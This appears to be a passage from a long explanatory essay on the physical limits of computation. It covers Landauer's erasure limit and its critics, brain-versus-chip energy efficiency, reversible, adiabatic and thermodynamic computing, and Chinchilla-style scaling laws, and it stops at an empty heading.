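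The AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is closer to the question, because those equations describe turbulence, one of Landgrebe and Smith's favourite examples of a complex system. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the same problem, thinks deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. OpenAI's proof had not provided that insight by late September. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans" and that mathematicians can't learn much from it yet, though they might after it is seriously rewritten.

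Tao worries that AI companies are producing answers without the insight into why an approach worked, which often matters more to the field than the answer (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*). His concern bears on Landgrebe and Smith's comparison with the calculus, which changed science because other people could learn it and apply it to problems that Newton and Leibniz had never considered. Nobody has yet derived a general method for complex systems from the AI proofs of 2026.

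A new mathematical method might not be enough to model a brain. A mathematician could prove the Riemann hypothesis from axioms alone, but no axioms determine how strongly two neurons in a rat's cortex affect each other, or how that changes when the rat learns something. Better mathematics could reduce the number of measurements a brain model needs, perhaps by a great deal, but researchers would still have to make the rest.

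## The least energy and the greatest speed that physics allows a computer

Even with an adequate model of a brain, we would still need a machine to run it. Landgrebe and Smith's argument doesn't depend on this, but their remark about thermodynamics makes the physical limits of computers relevant. Physical laws set a minimum for the heat a computer gives off and a maximum for its speed and memory. Better engineering can't remove these limits, so it matters how close chips and brains come to them.

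### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. An operation erases information if nobody could work out its input from its output. For example, adding 3 and 4 and keeping only the 7 erases information, because the 7 could also have come from 2 and 5.

The simplest case is a single bit. Imagine a particle in a box with two compartments, where left stands for 0 and right for 1. If both are equally likely, the memory has an entropy of *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and 2 is the number of possible states. To erase the bit, a device moves the particle to the left, whichever side it started on. Only one state is now possible, so the entropy has fallen to *k* ln 1, which is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the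 surroundings must gain at least *k* ln 2. Surroundings at temperature *T* gain an entropy of *Q*/*T* when they absorb heat *Q*, which gives

*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2.

At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, would be enough to erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits at this limit.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) describe in *Information and thermodynamics* how they measured this heat in an experiment first reported in 2012. They stored one bit in the position of a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. A laser that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second held the bead at one spot or the other. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until the bead could cross over, moved the water so that it dragged the bead to the left, and brightened the laser again. They did this a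 few hundred times at each speed and calculated the heat from the bead's movements.

When the push lasted τ seconds, the average heat was about (0.69 + 8.15/τ) *kT*. Faster erasure therefore gave off more heat, with 2.3 *kT* for a 5-second push and 1.1 *kT* for a 20-second one. When the team fitted both constants in this formula to the data, the heat for an infinitely slow erasure was 0.72 *kT*, close to the predicted 0.693. Some single erasures gave off less heat than the limit because water molecules happened to knock the bead the right way. One 40-second push was so weak that about a fifth of the attempts failed. Its successful erasures averaged only 0.59 *kT*, but the limit for such unreliable erasure is also lower, at about 0.19 *kT*. The team did not measure the heat from dimming and brightening the laser. In simulations, it was about a tenth of the limit.

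Other physicists have since tested the limit on memories more like those in computers. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, 2014) reported that erasing bits stored in tiny magnets released heat consistent with the limit, and a 2016 measurement with such magnets gave 4.2 × 10^-21 joules, 44 per cent above the minimum. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which researchers moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing any information and lost much less energy than *kT* ln 2. The minimum therefore applies to erasing, and computers that avoided erasing could in principle use less energy.

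### Norton's objection

The philosopher of physics John Norton has argued since 2005 that the usual derivation is unsound. Before the erasure, the particle is already on one side or the other, even if nobody knows which. Norton thinks its entropy is therefore the same before and after, so the surroundings need not gain entropy to compensate. In the standard procedure, the heat comes from lowering the barrier between the compartments, which lets the particle move between them. Norton says nobody has proved that every way of erasing a bit needs such a step.

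A different derivation seems to avoid this problem. The laws of motion never take two different states of an isolated system to the same state. A device that turns both 0 and 1 into 0 must therefore leave some trace of the old bit in its surroundings, and a trace scattered among many molecules is heat. This is true whatever anyone knows about the bit, as long as the same procedure has to work for both values. *Physical Foundations* similarly defends the principle as a rigorous consequence of statistical physics. The experiments support the principle but cannot prove that every procedure obeys the limit, because they show only that certain procedures approach it.

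Norton also argues that molecular-scale machines need much more than *kT* ln 2 to work reliably, because random jolts keep undoing their steps. For a step to be 20 times as likely to have finished as not, it must create an entropy of *k* ln 20, or about 3*k*, which is over four times the *k* ln 2 in Landauer's limit. If Norton is right, practical machines can't reach Landauer's limit, and chips have less room to improve than that limit would allow.

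### Limits on speed and memory

In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a quantum system with an average energy *E* above its lowest possible energy needs at least a time

*t* = *h*/4*E*

to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell from the old one. Here *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A quantum state changes because its parts with different energies oscillate at different rates, and with little energy they oscillate slowly. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a machine can flip at most 6 × 10^33 bits a second, one after another, for each joule it contains. It needs to contain this energy but does not have to use it up. The theorem is less secure as a limit on whole computations, because in 2017 the physicist Stephen Jordan described quantum computations that need arbitrarily little energy for each step.

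Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962, by counting all of a computer's mass as energy. Since *E* = *mc*², a computer of mass *m* could process at most *mc*²/*h* bits a second, or 1.4 × 10^50 for each kilogram. A computer with the mass of the earth could try every 256-bit key in about two minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take about 10^72 years. No real machine will come close to this speed, because it would have to use all the energy in its matter, and a kilogram of matter contains as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb releases.

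Physics also limits memory. According to a bound that Jacob Bekenstein found in 1981, a sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most

*I* = 2π*RE*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits,

where ħ is *h*/2π and *c* is the speed of light. Bekenstein reasoned that if an object could hold more, dropping it into a black hole would reduce the total entropy of the universe, against the second law. For a sphere with the mass and volume of a human brain, the bound is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. If each of a brain's 10^15 synapses stores five bits, the brain uses only about two parts in 10^27 of this. The bound does support one premise of the argument from the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, because it implies that a brain has only a finite number of distinguishable states.

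Of the limits in this section, only the speed of light already troubles engineers. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, point out that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Light takes about 330 nanoseconds, or 600 clock cycles, to cross a data centre 100 metres long, and signals in cables are slower. Chips at opposite ends of the building can still work on the same problem, but they cannot wait for each other at every step.

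Brains also face signal delay, and their signals are much slower than light. Their fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal needs about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer that long could have as little internal delay as a brain.

### From erasures to FLOP per joule

AI developers measure computing work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Converting Landauer's limit into FLOP requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates about ten. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit answer erases eight bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. At room temperature, the limit is then about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.

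Nvidia's Rubin, a leading AI chip of 2026, performs about 1.75 × 10^16 8-bit FLOP a second and draws around 2 kilowatts, or roughly 10^13 FLOP per joule. The limit is about three million times higher.

Ten erasures is an optimistic figure for an ordinary chip. Ho and colleagues describe a simple circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers that contains 16 logic gates and 12 small adders, most of which erase information. To reach ten erasures, a chip would have to keep the intermediate results and undo them afterwards. An ordinary chip would therefore use more energy than the limit even if every part were perfect.

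### Why chips use so much more

Part of the gap exists because chips must be reliable. Heat jostles the electrons in a chip and can flip a bit if the energy barrier *E* that protects it is too low. The chance of an error is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), which is one half if *E* is only *kT* ln 2. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and 1.83 billion clock cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, limiting errors to one a year requires a barrier of about 61 *kT*, almost 90 times the Landauer limit. In ordinary chips, nearly all of this energy turns into heat at every switch.

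Wires use much more energy. A chip sends a bit by charging a wire, which takes about ½*CV*² of energy, where *V* is the voltage and *C* is the capacitance, the charge the wire takes up per volt. For a wire one millimetre long at 0.7 volts, this is about 5 × 10^-14 joules, or 17 million times the Landauer limit. Smaller transistors do little to reduce this energy, because the capacitance of a centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Lower voltages reduce it, but below about 0.2 volts transistors leak so much current that the total energy rises again.

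Ho and colleagues collected typical energy costs for modern chips, which the table compares with the Landauer limit.

| Step | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP | 1.5 × 10^-13 | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10^-12 | 1.7 billion |

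By these figures, fetching a single 16-bit number from main memory takes about as much energy as 500 FLOP. Chip designers save energy by having the chip use each fetched number many times, which works well for the large multiplications in neural networks.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how efficient such chips could become if engineers improved every part as far as seems possible. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule, which could easily be wrong by a factor of five. That is about 200 times better than the H100, after adjusting for the H100's higher precision. For 8-bit numbers, the ceiling would be about 1.2 × 10^15, still 25,000 times below the Landauer figure. This is a technical limit, because it assumes that chips remain digital, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of every switch as heat, none of which the laws of nature require.

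### How much computing a brain does

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Even if it spent all of that on erasing bits at Landauer's minimum, it could erase only about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP took ten erasures, that would allow 7 × 10^20 FLOP a second.

The real figure is probably far lower. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, whose theorem on prediction came up earlier, says that estimates of this kind will be much too high. He expects a neuron to be very far from the theoretical limit because it uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre.

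*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares several ways of estimating the computing power needed to do what a brain does. One starts from the number of signals that arrive at synapses, roughly 10^13 to 10^15 a second, and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. Another scales up from a part of the brain that engineers can imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does about a billion calculations a second, and that the whole brain, which is about 100,000 times as large, does about 10^14. But neuroscientists have since found that the retina does more than Moravec assumed.

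Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP a second would be enough to match what a brain can do, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10^21. Emulating the brain's cells in detail may take much more computing.

Counting parts can also be very misleading. Carlsmith applied the same approach to the V100, an older Nvidia chip, by allowing one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle. This gave 2 × 10^19 FLOP a second, but the chip does about 10^14. Someone who didn't know how the V100 worked would have overestimated its speed by a factor of 200,000. Counting synapses could instead underestimate the brain's speed if synapses do more complicated work than neuroscientists think.

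If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, it gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, only about five times as many as Rubin. With Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17, the brain could be anywhere from 20 times less to 500 times more efficient than Rubin. An H100 already performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, but it has far too little memory for 10^15 synapses.

### Whether the brain is close to the limit

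Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's energy use is within about a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limits for a machine of its size. The figures above give a factor of about 600,000. Cannell gets a smaller gap by including energy requirements that Landauer's formula leaves out.

Cannell thinks the need for reliability can raise the energy used per bit about 50 times. Wiring also takes energy. Cannell treats a nerve fibre as a chain of molecule-sized pieces that each lose energy whenever a bit passes, and concludes that the brain's signals need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Cannell also assumes that a synapse multiplies signals with about 8-bit precision by letting many charged particles through. Random variation in their number would make the result too imprecise unless there were about 100,000 of them, so the synapses would need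 another 0.1 to 1 watt. If these estimates are right, evolution has left little room to improve the brain's energy efficiency, since the brain uses only 10 to 20 watts in total.

DaemonicSigil replies in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that thermodynamics requires none of this extra energy. A machine could recover most of the energy that keeps a bit reliable. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. A digital circuit could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using roughly 5 × 10^-20 joules, about 1/20,000 of what Cannell allows for a synapse. Steven Byrnes's *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* disputes Cannell's figures for wires, and another critic calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable would use less energy than Cannell's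 supposed minimum.

A commenter in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* doubts that synapses work anywhere near the least energy that physics allows. Each time a signal crosses a synapse, thousands of molecules and ions move across cell membranes, and the cell has to use energy to pump them back. Cannell answers that a synapse also stores a connection's strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it, and that doing this accurately takes many particles. The commenter was not persuaded that this explains why so many particles are needed.

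In the discussion, Cannell agreed that the claim covers only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each step as heat, and so conceded the main point about physics. Cannell may still be right that it will be hard to build something much more efficient than a brain out of conventional parts, but this would be a technical limit.

Some limits apply only to brains. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports research suggesting that evolution could not make people much cleverer by adding neurons or speeding up their signals, because neurons communicate by noisy chemical exchanges. A computer does not have to use neurons, but it needs more power to run faster. Cannell estimates that a machine as efficient as a brain would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster than one, and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. The faster machine would have to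 be much larger than a head, or it would become hotter than the surface of the sun.

Being less efficient than a brain might not matter much. A commenter in the prize discussion points out that a machine using a thousand times as much power as a brain would still be cheap to run. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its 20 kilowatts would cost $2 an hour, well below the minimum wage in most rich countries.

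Since brains exist, thermodynamics allows human-level intelligence, and it need not take much energy. In its first 20 years, a brain uses roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours, including the energy for everything its owner learns. That much electricity would cost about $350 at the same price. But engineers can't work out how to build a brain from the amount of energy it uses. Carlsmith assumes in every estimate that someone has the right software, and warns that it may be very hard to create.

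## Ways to compute with less energy

Present chips use thousands to millions of times as much energy per operation as Landauer's limit of *kT* ln 2 per erased bit. Engineers could reduce this energy use by cooling the chip, avoiding erasure, or giving up precision that a task doesn't need. Avoiding erasure could even take a computer below the limit.

### Cooling the chip

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature. At 4 kelvin, about the temperature of liquid helium, erasing a bit takes at least 3.8 × 10^-23 joules, 75 times less than at 300 kelvin. But this heat has to leave the cold chip, and heat doesn't flow from cold to warm by itself. By the second law of thermodynamics, even an ideal refrigerator needs

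(*T*ₕ − *T*ₗ)/*T*ₗ = (300 − 4)/4 = 74

joules of work for each joule it removes at 4 kelvin and releases at 300. Each joule spent on erasing therefore costs 75 joules in all, and 75 × 3.8 × 10^-23 is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, the Landauer limit at room temperature. The same thing happens at any chip temperature, because *kT*ₗ ln 2 × *T*ₕ/*T*ₗ = *kT*ₕ ln 2.

Real refrigerators are much less efficient than ideal ones. Croot, Nowrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing*, report that the usual coolers for quantum computers draw about 1,500 watts for each watt of heat they remove near 4 kelvin. Large helium plants draw about 220. With the usual coolers, erasing a bit at Landauer's limit near 4 kelvin would take 20 times as much energy, including cooling, as erasing it at the limit at room temperature.

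Some cold devices come close to the Landauer limit, excluding the energy used to cool them. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, studied a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconducting film, which could store a bit by sitting in one of two places. They pushed it back and forth at 4.2 kelvin with an alternating current, tracked it with a magnetic sensor, and calculated the work from its lag behind the force. For the best pair of places, a full cycle required about four times the Landauer limit at that temperature. Driving the vortex 100,000 times a second instead of 300 raised the work about tenfold. These cycles moved the bit without erasing it, and the team studied erasure only through calculations.

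Amir (2026) notes in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that refrigeration shrinks the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. At 1,500 watts of refrigeration power per watt of heat removed, the advantage falls to less than 700-fold. That would still be a great improvement, but a working memory would also need wires and a way to read the bits.

Cooling can also help ordinary chips, because cold transistors leak less current and can run at lower voltages. *Optimized Cryo-CMOS Technology* (He, Xin and colleagues, 2024) reports 37 per cent lower power consumption at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An ideal refrigerator needs 2.9 joules of work to remove each joule of heat at that temperature, so a chip has to cut its own consumption by 74 per cent to break even. Unless the 37 per cent already includes refrigeration, total power consumption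 would rise.

All these figures assume the heat ends up in surroundings at 300 kelvin. A computer in deep space could radiate its heat into a background of 2.7 kelvin without a refrigerator. But a surface at 4 kelvin radiates so weakly that getting rid of each watt would take about nine hectares of it.

### Computing without erasing

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so it erases information whenever it outputs 0. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a reversible computation as one in which every output comes from exactly one input and each step can run backwards.

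The Toffoli gate is a reversible replacement for AND. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits.

Landauer considered a computer that never erased anything, but decided the idea was a dead end because its record of intermediate results would soon fill the memory (Quanta Magazine, *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, 2025). In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear the record without erasing it. The computer calculates the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards.

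Suppose a machine must check whether three bits *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1. It has two scratch bits, *s* and *t*, and a bit *r* for the answer, all three starting at 0. The table shows how they change when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1.

| Step | *s* | *t* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute: flip *s* if *a* and *b* are 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute: flip *t* if *s* and *c* are 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
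| Copy: flip *r* if *t* is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncompute: flip *t* if *s* and *c* are 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uncompute: flip *s* if *a* and *b* are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both scratch bits return to 0 whatever the inputs are, so the machine can reuse them. Only the inputs and the answer remain. A calculation with a billion steps and a 1,000-bit answer would leave 1,000 new bits to erase, instead of up to a billion.

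Running the whole computation backwards roughly doubles the time, and scratch bits accumulate until the reversal starts. In 1989 Bennett showed how to save memory by uncomputing in stages. Suppose a program consists of 1,024 segments, and the simple method stores a checkpoint after each one. By undoing and repeating earlier segments, the machine can use 63 checkpoints and take about four times as long as an ordinary computer, or use 11 and take 58 times as long.

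### Charging wires slowly

Reversible gates save no energy if they are built in the ordinary way. *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (2026) estimates that a Toffoli gate made from about 16 ordinary transistors uses 10^-15 joules, about 350,000 times the Landauer limit. Most of the energy loss in such circuits comes from sudden charging and discharging.

An ordinary switch connects a wire to the full supply voltage *V* at once, which turns ½*CV*² into heat, where *C* is the wire's capacitance. Suppose the supply instead raises its voltage steadily over a time *t*. The current is then *CV*/*t*, and a resistance *R* produces heat of

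(*CV*/*t*)² × *R* × *t* = (*RC*/*t*)*CV*²,

as long as *t* is much longer than *RC*. With *t* = 100*RC*, this is 0.01*CV*², a fiftieth of the ordinary loss. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. The formula has no minimum, so slower charging always loses less.

The supply must also take the charge back gradually, starting from the voltage already on the wire. That voltage depends on which bit the wire holds, so the circuit must still contain that information. Otherwise, the supply may start at the wrong voltage, and energy is again lost suddenly. For this reason, *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for converting ordinary circuits into adiabatic ones, warns that erasing a bit in such a circuit dissipates more than *kT* ln 2. The tool also compares the energy saved with the extra lines, unwanted outputs and uncomputing steps that reversibility requires.

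Slow chips are less of a problem for AI than for most computing, because many chips can share the work. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British company Vaire Computing, explains in an article by FirstPrinciples that a chip running at half the clock speed does half as many operations and uses half the energy for each, so it needs a quarter of the power. Two such chips can therefore do the same work as one at full speed, using half the power.

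But the second chip may cost more than the electricity it saves. If an AI chip costs $30,000 and draws one kilowatt, its electricity costs about $4,400 over five years at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and halving that bill would save only $2,200. Transistors also leak more current when each operation takes longer, so slowing a chip beyond some point increases the energy used per operation.

Occasional errors also set a minimum on the energy a reversible computer uses. If one gate in a million goes wrong, correcting the error requires identifying that gate, which takes about 20 bits of information that the machine eventually has to erase. That is still far fewer bits than it would erase if it erased one at every gate.

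### Reversible chips so far

Engineers at MIT built reversible chips in the 1990s, but extra components and longer circuit paths used up some of the energy saved. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell.

DeBenedictis attributes the energy loss to the power supply. To recycle energy, a resonator passes it back and forth between the chip's wires and a coil, much as a pendulum's energy alternates between height and speed. The higher the resonator's quality factor, *Q*, the less energy it loses. With a *Q* of 100, it loses about 6 per cent in each cycle, even if the transistors lose none. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting coils, which would need cooling, and calculates that a leading AI chip such as Nvidia's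 B200 would require hundreds of layers of them.

Vaire's first chip, Ice River, has a built-in resonator. In May 2025 the company said the technology could halve energy use, but Kahn (2025) reported in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* that this estimate came from computer simulations of the resonator alone. Earley told Clarke in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the chip's logic was deliberately simple and unoptimized. It consisted of adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a row.

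Vaire presented measurements that September. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, the energy-recovery factors were 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 million cycles a second. The factor is the energy that a conventional driver loses divided by the energy that the resonator loses, so the savings were about 44 and 29 per cent. The simulations had predicted a factor of 2. Quantum Zeitgeist describes the array as reclaiming 1.77 times the energy that a conventional circuit would lose, which, taken literally, would mean that it gave back more energy than it received.

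These figures are Vaire's own. Neal Anderson, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Kahn that beating a conventional chip doing the same computation in a standard circuit style would be a significant step. Vaire's comparison with a conventional driver is an easier test because it leaves out the overhead of making the logic reversible. Vaire acknowledges in its *Software Whitepaper* that its method needs more silicon area. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes the company's early silicon as a proof of concept, not a commercial product.

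A large gap remains between such measurements and model predictions. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) calculated that adiabatic circuits could reduce switching energy about tenfold, even with pessimistic assumptions about the transistors. Thermodynamics doesn't prevent this reduction, so the difficulty is technical.

### Letting heat supply the randomness

Ordinary chips use energy to keep heat from flipping their bits. Many AI programs need random numbers, so these chips have to calculate numbers that look random. A "thermodynamic" computer uses the random motion caused by heat as its source of randomness.

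Let *U*(*x*) be the energy of a device in state *x*. If the device is left alone at temperature *T*, it moves randomly among its states, and the share of time it spends in each is proportional to e^(−*U*(*x*)/*kT*). An engineer can make a bit that is 1 nine times out of ten by giving state 1 an energy *kT* ln 9, or about 2.2 *kT*, below that of state 0. Connections between many such bits make some patterns more likely than others. Training adjusts these connections until the likely patterns resemble, for example, pictures of shoes.

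Such devices can also do arithmetic. A spring with stiffness *a*, under a steady force *b*, has an average position of *b*/*a* however much it jiggles, so measuring the average gives *b* divided by *a*. The average positions of many connected springs give the solution to a system of linear equations.

*Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) describes thermal noise as a source of energy for these machines. The machines still need a power supply to set up the energies, read the result and start again, because the second law forbids drawing net work from noise at a single temperature. *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission* (2026) found in a simulation that a design can move heat from the parts that hold information to the parts that control them, which may make cooling easier.

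Normal Computing, a company in New York, built a small machine from eight connected electrical circuits on a printed board. In 2025 its researchers reported in *Nature Communications* that the machine could draw samples from bell-shaped distributions and invert eight-by-eight matrices. A laptop inverts matrices of that size in microseconds, so the experiment tested the principle rather than its usefulness. That August the company announced that it had sent the design of a chip, CN101, to be manufactured. It predicted energy savings of up to a thousandfold on some tasks, but did not yet have a chip on which to measure them.

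Extropic, an American company, claimed in October 2025 that its design could generate small black-and-white pictures of clothes with about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics chip. That estimate came from a model of a complete machine that Extropic had not built. The company had measured a random-bit circuit in silicon, which used about 3.5 × 10^-16 joules per bit, over 100,000 times the Landauer limit.

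Simulated devices get much closer to what physics allows. In *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, Whitelam (2026) trained such a device on a standard classification task, and it did as well as a simple neural network. It operated within 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency possible under a theorem that relates heat, running time and how far the device's state has to change.

Thermodynamic computers save energy by giving up accuracy or taking longer. The error in an average of random samples shrinks with the square root of their number, so one more correct decimal place takes 100 times as many samples. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), which has a co-author from Normal Computing, derives lower limits on the product of energy, time and inaccuracy. These machines therefore suit tasks that need random samples or rough answers, but not tasks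 that need exact ones, such as keeping a bank's accounts.

### Fewer digits and shorter journeys

To date, AI developers have saved far more energy by using shorter numbers. Multiplying two 32-digit binary numbers by hand means combining 1,024 pairs of digits, while two 8-digit numbers need only 64. In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University reported that chips of an older generation typically used 3.7 × 10^-12 joules to multiply 32-bit floating-point numbers and 0.2 × 10^-12 joules to multiply 8-bit whole numbers, about 18 times less. Shorter numbers also take less energy to fetch from memory. The saving depends on whether the program can tolerate rounding, as trained neural networks often can.

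Some of the saving disappears in a complete system. *Compute Before You Digitize* (2026) models the control electronics of a quantum computer and finds that a simpler number format cuts power per qubit by a factor of 4.3, from 7.35 to 1.71 milliwatts. Doing part of the work with continuous signals, before digitizing them, halves the remaining power.

Doing the arithmetic inside the memory also saves the energy of fetching each number, which can be hundreds of times the energy of using it. In one method, each memory cell stores a number as an electrical conductance *G*. A voltage *V* across the cell produces a current *GV*, and currents that meet in a wire add up. The current in the wire is therefore Σ*GV*, the sum of products that neural networks compute most often, and the stored numbers never leave the memory.

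In a 2023 speech recognition test, IBM researchers measured up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule on a chip that calculates with electric currents. That is about as efficient as Nvidia's Rubin three years later, although IBM used an older manufacturing process. Such chips must tolerate noise in their cells, and they use energy to convert the results into digits. Another IBM chip from 2023, NorthPole, keeps its numbers digital but places memory beside the arithmetic circuits. It classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics chip made with a similar process. But NorthPole can hold only 224 megabytes, so a large language model has to be spread over many chips.

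### The law and the assumptions

Landauer's formula combines the second law with assumptions about the computer, such as that it erases a bit and releases the resulting entropy as heat at temperature *T*. In 2011 Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett argued that erasure need not release heat, because a memory made of particles with spin could in theory use angular momentum instead of energy, though it would still have to move the entropy elsewhere.

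Other constraints keep the energy use of brains and phones far above Landauer's minimum. In Frankel (2022), *The Thermodynamic Limits of Intelligence*, Wolpert says, for example, that a brain has to be made of noisy neurons and that phone makers have to use CMOS, the standard chip technology. These constraints are not fixed like the second law, since engineers can replace CMOS if they find something better. *kT* ln 2 is a limit in principle, but it applies only to erasing a bit by releasing heat, not to computing in general.

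## Scaling forecasts and the physical supplies they depend on

Cheaper computing operations matter to AI developers because they have improved their models largely by using more operations. Since 2020 they have planned this growth with *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. Forecasters extend such curves to estimate when AGI might arrive, but the curves can continue only if there is enough electricity, chips and data.

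### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and recorded how well each predicted text. They measured the *loss*, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word or part of a word (the *token*) that actually came next. Their results fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

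where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and its data became, because text itself is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is".

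DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, took nearly as much computing power to train. It was four times as large but had only 300 billion training tokens, and the formula gives it a higher loss of 1.99. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests. The result corrected a scaling law OpenAI published in 2020, which had led developers to build models too large for their data. The new rule of thumb was about 20 tokens for each parameter.

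The Chinchilla formula then needed correcting too. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, recovered much of the data from a graph in the paper and found that the published constants fitted it badly. Their own fit had an irreducible loss of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. The two versions nearly agree for Chinchilla itself, at 1.94 and 1.97, but diverge at larger scales. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.81, which is about the lowest the corrected one allows at any scale.

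### Loss and ability

The formula predicts a model's average error, or loss, without describing how the model works or including any terms for grammar, memory or reasoning. Developers have relied on such predictions. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss before it finished training the model in 2022, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. So engineers can predict something useful about a system without a synoptic model of it, though average error is very different from the behaviour Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

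A lower loss doesn't show which abilities a model will have. In one test described in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, models had to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, so anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it got nearly every question right.

The loss is still useful for measuring progress. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, in November 2026 OpenAI published how its models' *perplexity* had improved over time and proposed using perplexity to pace AI development. Perplexity is *e*^*L*, so a loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

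### Extending a trend in test scores

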